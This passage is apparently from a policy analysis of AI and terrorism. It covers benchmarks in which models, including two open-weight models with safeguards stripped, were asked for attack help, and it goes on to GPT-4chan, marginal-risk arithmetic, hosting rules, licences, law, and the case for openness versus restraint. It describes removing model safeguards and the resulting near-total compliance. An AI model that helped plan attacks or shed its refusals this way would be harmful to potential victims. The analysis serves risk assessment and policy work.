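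About a third of the responses gave usable help. The models refused fully in 57% of cases, and in another 15% they began with a refusal but then supplied the content. Of the 43% of responses that weren't full refusals, roughly one in four gave little practical help. Tech Against Terrorism argues that the severity of the help matters more than the refusal rate.

A third of the responses were helpful, which ICCT mistakenly describes as a third of the models giving helpful responses. The helpful responses could have come from nearly all of the models, so switching to another mainstream chatbot may make little difference to an attacker.

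Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, which has open weights, ranked safest, with the Chinese model MiniMax close behind. Only four of the 27 models were closed, so the comparison between open and closed models is uneven. The results still show that a developer can release an open-weight model that usually refuses such requests. But the test also included two open models whose safeguards someone had removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

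The single-question benchmark probably understates what a persistent user could get. In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all given its investigators viable plans for terrorist attacks. Claude was among the safest models on the benchmark, so a good score doesn't mean that an assistant will resist a determined investigator.

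Tech Against Terrorism has since tested more than 130 models, and three in five failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026). The bar was high. A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave even one complete, specific answer on a mass-casualty subject. Suppose a model gives such an answer to one request in 200, independently each time. In a test with 200 such requests, its chance of failing would be:

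**1 − (199/200)²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%**

Three in five models could therefore fail even if they refused nearly all of the worst requests. A strict rule makes sense when one answer could contribute to a massacre, but the result doesn't show that three in five models routinely help terrorists.

Both benchmarks grade only the text of responses, so they don't test uplift directly. A direct test would give the responses to people and measure whether they could do something they otherwise couldn't, which would be unethical for most of these subjects. Both benchmarks also test general models and altered versions of them. No published benchmark of this kind seems to have included a model fine-tuned on extremist writing.

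### Willingness and know-how

A model can help an attacker only if it has useful information and does not refuse to provide it. A large general model gets most of its information about chemistry, maps or military tactics from pretraining on an enormous collection of ordinary text. A few million extremist forum posts add very little. The posts are mostly insults, arguments and conspiracy theories, and they contain many technical mistakes.

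Training on extremist writing mainly affects how readily a model complies with requests. In earlier experiments, fine-tuning on slanted or hostile material made models less restrained, so an extremist-trained model will probably refuse less. But the two stripped models in the benchmark already complied with nearly every request without ideological training. Extremist training is therefore a less direct way for an attacker to get the same compliance, and it may make the model less coherent, as training on raw web documents did in the experiments by Vetter and colleagues.

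A movement could train a model on its instruction manuals instead of its forum posts. This would add some relevant knowledge, particularly about subjects that only the movement writes about. But anyone who has enough manuals to train a model can also read them or paste them into a general model's prompt.

The more important choice for an attacker is between a large hosted model and a smaller local one:

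**chance of useful help = chance the model knows × chance it answers**

In an invented example, a hosted model can answer 90% of an attacker's questions but refuses 60% of those, so it helps with 36%. A small local model can answer only 40% but refuses just 5% of those, so it helps with 38%. The calculation depends only on these two rates, not on whether the model has an extremist outlook. A model without safeguards may therefore have little or no advantage over a more capable model that often refuses. That advantage grows as open models improve, because they can answer more questions and still rarely refuse.

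### Whether AI makes terrorists more efficient or transforms terrorism

Many specialists expect AI to help terrorists do what they already do faster and better, without giving them fundamentally new abilities. Subrahmanian expects AI's effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary" and terrorists to rely overwhelmingly on commercial and open-source tools. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, from West Point's terrorism research centre, says AI could make it easier to research targets and carry out remote reconnaissance, but treats the invention of new methods of attack as a theoretical possibility.

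The history of terrorists' use of technology supports this view. Broekaert and Clarke cite the scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin, who argues that violent extremists typically adopt technology that is cheap, simple, easy to hide and available off the shelf. A mainstream chatbot on a phone meets all of these criteria except being easy to hide, because the company can see the conversation. An open-weight model stripped of its safeguards is easier to hide but harder to set up. Training a model on extremist writing adds cost and effort without improving it on any of Cronin's criteria, which may be the simplest explanation for why violent groups haven't done it.

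The case for expecting a transformation depends more on forecasts. The Middle East Media Research Institute spent three years collecting examples of jihadist groups and lone attackers experimenting with language models. The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025) quotes a warning, published with the findings, that the biggest benefit to jihadists may come from discovering unknown weaknesses in infrastructure. The Mexican theft makes this more plausible, since unskilled hackers used AI to find and exploit weaknesses. But they stole records rather than causing deaths, and the warning describes a potential use.

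Some of Juelich's interviewees said Boko Haram had previously considered mass-casualty weapons. She describes the group's use of AI as conventional so far, but treats the interviewees' enthusiasm as a reason to take the risk of chemical and biological weapons seriously. General models also pose that risk, which grows with their scientific ability.

The efficiency argument is good evidence against predictions of a new kind of terrorism, but it doesn't establish that the added harm is small. A group that already kills many people can kill more without a new kind of attack. For Boko Haram, a modest improvement in tactics, repeated over hundreds of operations, could kill more people than one spectacular innovation.

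Hall reached a similar conclusion about the size of the effect. Computer Weekly quotes his view that gains "may be incremental rather than dramatic" and are likely to matter more for lone attackers than for organised groups, because a lone attacker has no expert to ask. The Nigerian evidence suggests that organised groups gain more. A group can test the advice it gets, discard what fails and teach the rest to others. A lone attacker has to decide which answers to trust and may get only one attempt. In October 2026 the head of MI5, Ken McCallum, said that terrorists had been caught trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and attack methods (LADbible, *MI5 Chief warns of growing terror AI threat*, 2026).

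### Purpose-built recruiters and ordinary chatbots

ISD's researchers and Allen interpret the 2025 report by Hall, who was then reviewing the UK's terrorism laws, differently. ISD's researchers read it as suggesting that mainstream models may pose a greater risk than chatbots built to radicalise people. Allen reads it as giving priority to the purpose-built "terrorist chatbot" and mentioning only briefly that lonely people might be vulnerable to one-to-one conversations with a chatbot. Allen himself argues that ordinary chatbots are probably the more likely danger in the near term.

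Present evidence supports the comparison. Allen points out that unless a model built for recruitment can seek people out, they have to find it and keep talking to it, and platforms or the authorities may take it down. The 17-year-old in the French case claims that ChatGPT helped to radicalise him. If that is true, it happened without anyone designing a model for recruitment or persuading him to download one.

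General and extremist-trained models are also less distinct than their names suggest. According to Matt Kriner, who directs the Institute for Countering Digital Extremism, would-be attackers have created chatbots modelled on the Columbine school shooters and talked to them. Such a user builds his own recruiter by giving a general model a name and a character. He gets some of what an extremist-trained model would offer without needing any training data, at least until the service's safeguards interrupt him.

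This could still change if a group with an established following offered its members a chatbot in place of a magazine. The group would already have followers, so it would avoid the main obstacle Allen identifies. Arya is an existing commercial example, from a platform with a far-right audience.

### What local use would hide

After an attack, a company that hosts a chatbot can give its records to the police, but no company has records of how someone used a model at home. Known cases will therefore tend to involve hosted chatbots, even if extremists use local models fairly often.

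The gap in the evidence is probably smaller for attacks than for other uses. After an attack or an arrest, police usually search the suspect's devices. A language model stored there takes up several gigabytes and may have left saved conversations, but police can still miss it if the disk is encrypted or nobody knows what to look for. If someone uses a local model to write propaganda or rehearse a grievance and never commits a crime, police won't search their devices.

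The lack of cases involving local models is weaker evidence against their use if investigators often miss them. Suppose a tenth of AI-assisted attackers use a local model, and thirty AI-assisted cases become public. If investigators spot local and hosted use equally well, the chance that none of the thirty involves a local model is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. If they spot local use only a third as often as hosted use, the chance rises to about 34%. Thirty cases without a local model would therefore be good evidence against widespread local use under the first assumption, but weak evidence under the second.

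Tech Against Terrorism's announcement gives the number of tools in its collection but doesn't name them, so one or more may have run locally. Court cases appear months or years after the conduct they describe, so the public record mostly reflects the models people were using some time ago.

Finding a local model on a suspect's computer wouldn't show that extremist training had mattered. The file might be an ordinary model, one with its safeguards removed, or one fine-tuned on propaganda, and it may not be possible to tell which from its name. An examiner would have to compare its answers with those of the original model, then establish from the saved conversations that the difference had affected what the suspect did.

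## What open release adds to the risk and what restrictions achieve

Anyone who publishes a model's weights permanently gives up control over it. How much that matters for a model trained on extremist writing depends on what people could do without the model. The value of any rule meant to keep such models off the internet depends on the same thing.

### What publication changes

Deleting a published model stops downloads only from the page that hosted it. Existing copies still work, and as Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, people can pass them from one computer to another even if the developer objects. The developer may also have no legal remedy. According to ConductAtlas' summary, *Hugging Face Terms of Service*, anyone who makes a repository public on the site gives every other user permanent, irrevocable rights to use and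 build on its contents.

A takedown can also prompt users to copy the models elsewhere. In May 2025, the image-model site Civitai announced that it would ban models of real people, which users had used to make pornography, and gave uploaders a short time before the models disappeared. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users organised on Discord, downloaded the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face. Those models had a large and devoted following, which an extremist text model may lack, but copies of GPT-4chan also remained available after Hugging Face blocked it.

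Who can monitor a published model's use depends on where it runs. Nobody can monitor it on a home computer, and a company that rents out general computing power usually doesn't know what its customers run. A service that hosts named models knows which ones its customers use, so it could refuse to offer a model trained on extremist writing or monitor its use.

Other people can also shrink a released model to fit a laptop, train it on a second forum or combine it with another model. Each of these changes the file, so a host that looks only for exact copies of a banned model will miss the altered versions.

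### Applying the marginal-risk framework

Kapoor and colleagues' framework has six steps, which an analyst applies to one threat at a time. For a model trained on extremist writing, the steps lead to quite different answers for online abuse and for violence.

| Step | Automated abuse on an ordinary forum | Help with planning an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | One person with modest skills and a few dozen accounts | A lone attacker or small cell that wants practical information |
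| Risk without the model | People write such abuse by hand, and general models without safeguards can write it too | Manuals, search engines and mainstream chatbots already offer information |
| Existing defences | Logins, posting limits, moderators and filters | Police work, controls on materials, chatbots that refuse |
| Evidence of added risk | GPT-4chan's 30,000 posts, with no comparison against the original GPT-J | No public case |
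| Ease of further defence | Fairly easy on large platforms, hard on small forums without staff | Much the same as for any open-weight model |
| Main assumption | A general model with a good prompt would do nearly as well | Useful knowledge comes from pretraining |

The first column deserves most of the attention because there is hardly any evidence on attacks, the worse outcome described in the second column.

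Kapoor and colleagues considered a similar case, sexual images of real people made without their consent. They concluded that nobody can stop the spread of general image models, since many run on a phone or laptop, but that a crackdown on models tailored to make such images is "feasible and warranted". A text model trained on extremist writing is also tailored, and its maker usually advertises its purpose, so a host could find and remove it about as easily. The case for removing it is weaker, though, because a general text model can already do much of the same work when given a few forum posts in a prompt.

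The framework's makers acknowledge that it can't account for dangers nobody has thought of and has no step for weighing the added risk against the benefits of a release. An analyst could therefore complete all six steps and still not know whether to publish.

### Two worked examples

An example with invented numbers shows how much the comparison with general models matters. If 1,500 people download an extremist-trained model, 4% of them (60 people) use it to attack others, and each does 50 units of harm, those 60 people do 3,000 units in total.

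If general open-weight models are near-perfect substitutes, those 60 people might have done 97% of the harm anyway. The share that depends on the release, u in the marginal-risk formula, is then 0.03:

**1,500 × 0.04 × 50 × 0.03 = 90 units**

If general models are poor substitutes, perhaps because they refuse or because moderators quickly spot their output, the same people might have done only 40% of the harm without the release. Then u is 0.6:

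**1,500 × 0.04 × 50 × 0.6 = 1,800 units**

The second answer is twenty times the first, and only u has changed. More downloads or more malicious users would raise both answers by the same factor. To estimate u, a researcher could, for instance, give some volunteers the extremist-trained model and others a general one, ask both groups for the same kind of text, and have moderators judge the results without publishing them, though nobody seems to have done this.

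A single value of u also averages over large differences between users. Of the 60 attackers, suppose 54 know how to prompt or alter a general model and would have done 98% of their harm without the release. The other six can only use something ready-made and would have done 20% of theirs. The release then adds 54 units of harm through the skilled majority and 240 through the six beginners, so a tenth of the attackers account for about 82% of the added harm. Koblentz-Stenzler's finding that far-right users shared GPT-4chan partly because it was easy to use fits this pattern. But that was in 2023, and beginners can now download general models already stripped of their safeguards, so the group that needs an extremist-trained model has probably shrunk a lot.

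### Why cheap fine-tuning weakens both sides

Opponents of restrictions often argue that a release adds little risk because anyone with some skill could make a similar model. If they're right, blocking the release also achieves little, because a host that refuses the model before anyone has downloaded it prevents exactly the harm that the release would have added. That harm is 90 units in one example above and 1,800 in the other. A host that acts late prevents less. If 70% of would-be users find a copy elsewhere, the harm prevented falls to 27 units in the first example and 540 in the second.

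People who want restrictions therefore can't argue both that fine-tuning is so cheap that extremist models will soon be everywhere and that removing one of them will protect many people. Their opponents have a problem too, because judging models one at a time can hide a real effect. Suppose ten people publish nearly identical models and general models are poor substitutes. Removing any one of the ten would prevent almost nothing, since its users would switch to the other nine, but removing all ten could prevent up to 1,800 units. A host that considered each model separately would see little reason to remove any of them.

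A general rule can therefore achieve more than its individual removals suggest, but only if people can't switch to general-purpose models, which the rule would leave online. Current evidence suggests that they often can switch for short abusive posts and for attack planning. It is less clear whether they can for thousands of posts in the style of one forum, where fine-tuning has its clearest advantage over a prompt.

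### Whether research needs a public text generator

The most practical claimed benefit of training models on extremist text is better detection, and De Kock and colleagues provide good evidence for it. They tested whether general models could define coded terms. They also trained a model called XLM-T on about nine million posts from each of the two forums, then trained it to classify texts that experts had labelled. The tasks included rating how urgently a text needs intervention on a five-point scale, and rating its radicalisation on a six-level scale from neutral to a call for action against other people.

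They scored the results with F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's labels that are right) with recall (the share of relevant texts it finds):

**F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)**

They calculated this for each level and gave each level equal weight in the average, so rare but serious texts counted as much as common ones. After training on the incel forum, the score for urgency rose from 64.6 to 68.1. The score for radicalisation level rose from 56.9 to 62.1 when the model also learned to predict a text's ideology. These gains are modest but useful for a moderation team that has to rank thousands of posts.

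The labelled texts came mostly from jihadists and the alt-right, so training on the incel forum helped the model recognise quite different movements. However, the gains were smaller for French texts than for English ones, and training on the white supremacist forum alone slightly lowered the urgency score unless the model learned a related task at the same time. The improvements in hate speech detection were more predictable. The white supremacist forum helped most clearly with detecting abuse of immigrants, and the incel forum with detecting abuse of women.

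XLM-T is an encoder, which reads a passage and returns a label, so this work did not require a program that writes extremist posts. The model learned the forums' language by filling in hidden words. De Kock and colleagues still thought the models and posts could be misused, including to generate toxic text or profile people unfairly, so they share them only with verified researchers who sign a memorandum on responsible use. They also suggest keeping models that write text separate from models that monitor it.

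Some research needs a text generator. Kilcher's proposed detection score compares the probabilities that two generators assign to a passage, but a hosted service could return those probabilities without letting anyone download the model. Studying what extremist training does inside a model is harder through a hosted service, because researchers need the weights to measure and alter internal activity, as Li and colleagues did with their 4chan models. Kapoor and colleagues add that companies' safety filters can block legitimate work, such as simulating how people behave online, including their toxic speech. Companies also retire old models, so other researchers can't repeat the experiments.

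These are good reasons to give the weights to researchers, but not to everyone. Vetted access still has drawbacks. Somebody has to read the applications, and a university researcher will qualify more easily than a volunteer moderator or an independent investigator. Hugging Face concluded that registration couldn't guarantee that GPT-4chan would be used only for research. Small platforms that mainly need detection may do better with ready-made tools. ROOST, an initiative that offers free, open-source safety software, is working with the Christchurch Call on tools for terrorist and extremist content. A forum's volunteers could use such tools without needing a model that writes propaganda.

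### Hosting rules and restricted downloads

Hosting sites are the easiest place to intervene, because most people find models through a few of them. GitHub, the main site for sharing code, bans propaganda, manifestos and any code that facilitates terrorism or violent extremism. It makes an exception for research and training data if projects keep the material to a minimum and give it a clear educational, documentary or critical context. An archive of manifestos for a detection project could qualify, but a model that writes new manifestos on request would be less likely to, because GitHub may remove even well-labelled material that it thinks people could misuse.

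Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* lists measures short of removing a flagged model, such as making it less visible in the site's feeds and asking the owner to put it behind an access request. Lower visibility mostly affects casual users, but that matters if beginners account for most of the added harm.

Australia has gone further and regulates the sites that host models. Its 2024 industry standard for *Designated Internet Services*, issued by eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, treats a site as a "model distribution platform" if it offers machine learning models and lets users upload them. The standard covers foreign sites to the extent that Australians use them. According to eSafety (2026), such a platform may have to require users to take appropriate steps to minimise the risk of a model generating child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. It may also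 have to provide reporting tools, respond promptly and deter people from using the site for such material.

The rule has already led a major host, Hugging Face, to change its terms. In November 2025 eSafety announced that the company had done so after the regulator raised concerns, and that it must act when it learns of a breach. Penalties for breaking an Australian industry standard can reach A$49.5 million. The regulator's evidence concerned child sexual exploitation, and its announcement includes no case of a model generating terrorist material. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* shows the new clause still in force in August 2026. ConductAtlas describes the clause as a duty on Australian users, whereas the regulator says it covers all account holders.

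Someone who uploads a model fine-tuned on neo-Nazi killers' manifestos could hardly claim to have minimised the risk of pro-terror output. A model trained on racist jokes might fall outside the clause on minimising that risk, though Hugging Face's ban on hate speech could still cover it. The clause arguably applies most strongly to general models with their safeguards removed, because the uploader has undone the steps that reduced the risk.

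Hosting sites can enforce their rules only when someone notices a violation. They can detect known propaganda by its digital fingerprint, but a model writes new text each time, and the fingerprint of the model file changes whenever someone alters it. An uploader can also leave the training data out of the description. Hosting rules therefore work best against people who want an audience, as Kilcher did, and worst against a small group sharing a file privately.

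### Licences, filtered data and tests before release

Many developers attach conditions to the use of their weights. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) notes that the policy in Llama 2's licence closely matches the risks that Meta tried to train out of the model, which include terrorism and hateful activities. A licence can't stop malicious users from ignoring it and running the model at home. The first LLaMA reached 4chan within about a week despite Meta's restrictions. A licence may still help when someone publicly posts an altered version, because it gives the original developer grounds to ask for its removal.

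Filtering extremist documents out of pretraining data acts much earlier, but it removes a lot of other text too. Take a collection in which one document in 2,000 is extremist or hateful, about the rate that the Dolma sample implied. In 200,000 documents there would be 100 such texts. A filter that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everything else would remove 90 of the targets and about 2,000 harmless documents:

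**90 / (90 + 1,999) ≈ 4%**

About 96% of what the filter deleted would be harmless, and much of it would probably be news reports, history and victims' accounts of abuse. The error rates are invented, but any filter for something this rare has the same problem unless it makes very few mistakes. De Kock and colleagues cite evidence that removing toxic text also affects how models represent queer communities, and they warn that it makes models worse at recognising extremism. Li and colleagues found that training a small model on some 4chan text made its toxic output easier to reduce afterwards.

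Filtering would also do little to stop someone who puts the missing documents back through fine-tuning.

Tests before release are more promising for general models than for models built to produce extremist text, where a test could only confirm that the model works. A developer who finds that a general model readily writes recruitment messages can fix it before release. But most tests measure how often a model refuses, and users of an open-weight model can remove its refusals, as two models altered this way in the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark showed. A more informative test would first try to remove the safeguards, then measure what the model can do.

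### How the law treats a published model

In the UK, the Terrorism Act 2006 makes it a crime to circulate a terrorist publication while intending to encourage terrorism or being reckless about whether it will. The Act defines a publication as something that contains matter to be read, listened to or watched. A file of model weights contains numbers, and any incitement appears only when someone runs the model and asks for it. A prosecutor could compare the file to a compressed folder with a pamphlet inside. The defence could answer that the folder always yields the same pamphlet, while a model's text depends on what the user types. No British court seems to have decided whether model weights count as a publication. Generated text is a simpler case, since posting it is the same offence as posting a pamphlet written by hand.

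The Terrorism Act 2000 also prohibits collecting or possessing information likely to be useful to a terrorist without a reasonable excuse. The courts have read this to mean practical information, so propaganda alone isn't enough. A model trained on weapons manuals would be much more likely to fall under the Act than one trained on forum abuse. For racist material with no link to terrorism, the closest offence is in the Public Order Act 1986, which covers threatening, abusive or insulting written material intended or likely to stir up racial hatred. It is again uncertain whether weights count as "written material".

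The EU's AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on their providers. Providers who publish a model's weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from most of the technical documentation requirements, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. They lose this exemption if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A hobbyist's fine-tuned model is very unlikely to come near that threshold.

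Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in 2025, a person who modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used for the original. For a given model, computing rises roughly in line with the amount of text:

**share of original computing ≈ text used in fine-tuning / text used in pretraining**

The archive used to train GPT-4chan has 134.5 million posts. Assuming 30 word fragments per post, which is a guess, it contains about 4 billion fragments, compared with the roughly 15 trillion Meta used to train Llama 3. Training Llama 3 on the archive once would therefore take about 0.03% of the computing used to train it originally, or about a thousandth of the threshold. The duties on providers therefore apply to the developers of large original models and will almost never apply to someone who makes an extremist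 version. That person is more likely to be covered by national laws against incitement to hatred, which EU countries are required to have.

Such models have the most legal protection in the United States. The First Amendment has no general exception for hate speech, and since *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) the government can punish advocacy of violence only if it is intended to produce imminent lawless action and likely to do so. Posting a model that someone might download a year later doesn't meet that test. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to express ideas. It is less clear whether model weights are protected, since people don't write them and can't read them. But a law that banned a model because its output was racist would target a viewpoint, which American courts rarely allow.

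Foreign terrorist organisations are an important exception. Federal law prohibits giving a designated group material support, including services and expert help, and in 2010 the Supreme Court upheld this even for some speech coordinated with such a group. A person who built a recruitment model for the Islamic State at its request could be prosecuted, while someone who independently trained one on posts from an American racist forum probably could not. The First Amendment restrains only the government, so GitHub and Hugging Face can refuse to host either model.

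### The case for openness

The argument that restrictions mostly affect people who obey them is a stronger defense of open release than Kilcher's demand for a named victim. If a host blocks a model, extremists who already have copies keep them, while researchers at institutions that are cautious about legal risk lose access. The remaining users are then more dangerous on average, and fewer outsiders understand the model.

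Any restriction also needs a definition of extremism, and the available definitions classify many texts differently. A historian might train a model on the newspapers of a banned party, and a government might call an opposition movement extremist. Kapoor and colleagues argue that closed models let a few developers decide what counts as acceptable behaviour, while open models spread that decision more widely. Openness also reduces dependence on a handful of models that could all fail in the same way. A defender of open release could find GPT-4chan disgusting and still reasonably think that a small, undocumented harm doesn't justify creating the means to suppress it.

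However, that machinery needn't be very large. Most of these arguments concern general models, which would remain available if a hosting site removed a few purpose-built ones. The argument about definitions is stronger, since hosts have to define what they prohibit, but a model whose maker says it was trained to reproduce neo-Nazi propaganda is not a borderline case.

### The case for restraint

Even a small added harm can justify restricting a model's release if hardly any benefit depends on making it public. The detection benefits shown so far came from models that can't write posts, and vetted access would preserve most of the other benefits. The harm falls mostly on members of the groups that the model was trained to abuse, who were not consulted.

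Irreversibility adds a reason to wait. Suppose, purely for illustration, that publishing a model brings 20 units of benefit and has a 1% chance of causing 1,000 units of harm. Publishing now is worth 10 units on average. Waiting a year might cost 4 units of benefit, but if the year reveals whether the model is dangerous, the maker can publish only when it is safe:

**0.99 × 16 ≈ 15.8 units**

Waiting is therefore better, even though publishing immediately also looked worthwhile. This argument works only if the maker learns something during the wait. A model on a locked server provides no evidence of how the public would misuse it, so a delay without tests or vetted access merely loses the 4 units.

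Czerwinsky and Macdonald argue for more targeted restraint. According to VOX-Pol's (2026) summary of the full report behind their articles, broad safety tests built around a model's capabilities will be inadequate because violent movements use the same tools differently. Czerwinsky and Macdonald therefore want developers to test for the language, symbols and habits of particular movements, with help from outside specialists, and to publish the results. These tests would improve general models, but they would have no effect on someone who trains a model to reproduce those symbols, because that person wants the output the tests are meant to catch.

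Their other main proposal is more useful against purpose-built models. They want AI developers, social media platforms and outside researchers to exchange warnings routinely, including about niche sites that would never join such a scheme. Parts of this already exist. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body, mapped extremist threats to AI products in a white paper (GIFCT, 2025) and set up a group in early 2026 for its members to share warning signs. The Frontier Model Forum does something similar for leading AI developers, though it doesn't specialise in terrorism.

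A researcher who saw a new extremist model spreading on a fringe board could use such a channel to alert the hosts and the platforms whose users were likely to be targeted. The platforms could prepare their filters even if the hosts acted too late to stop the model spreading.
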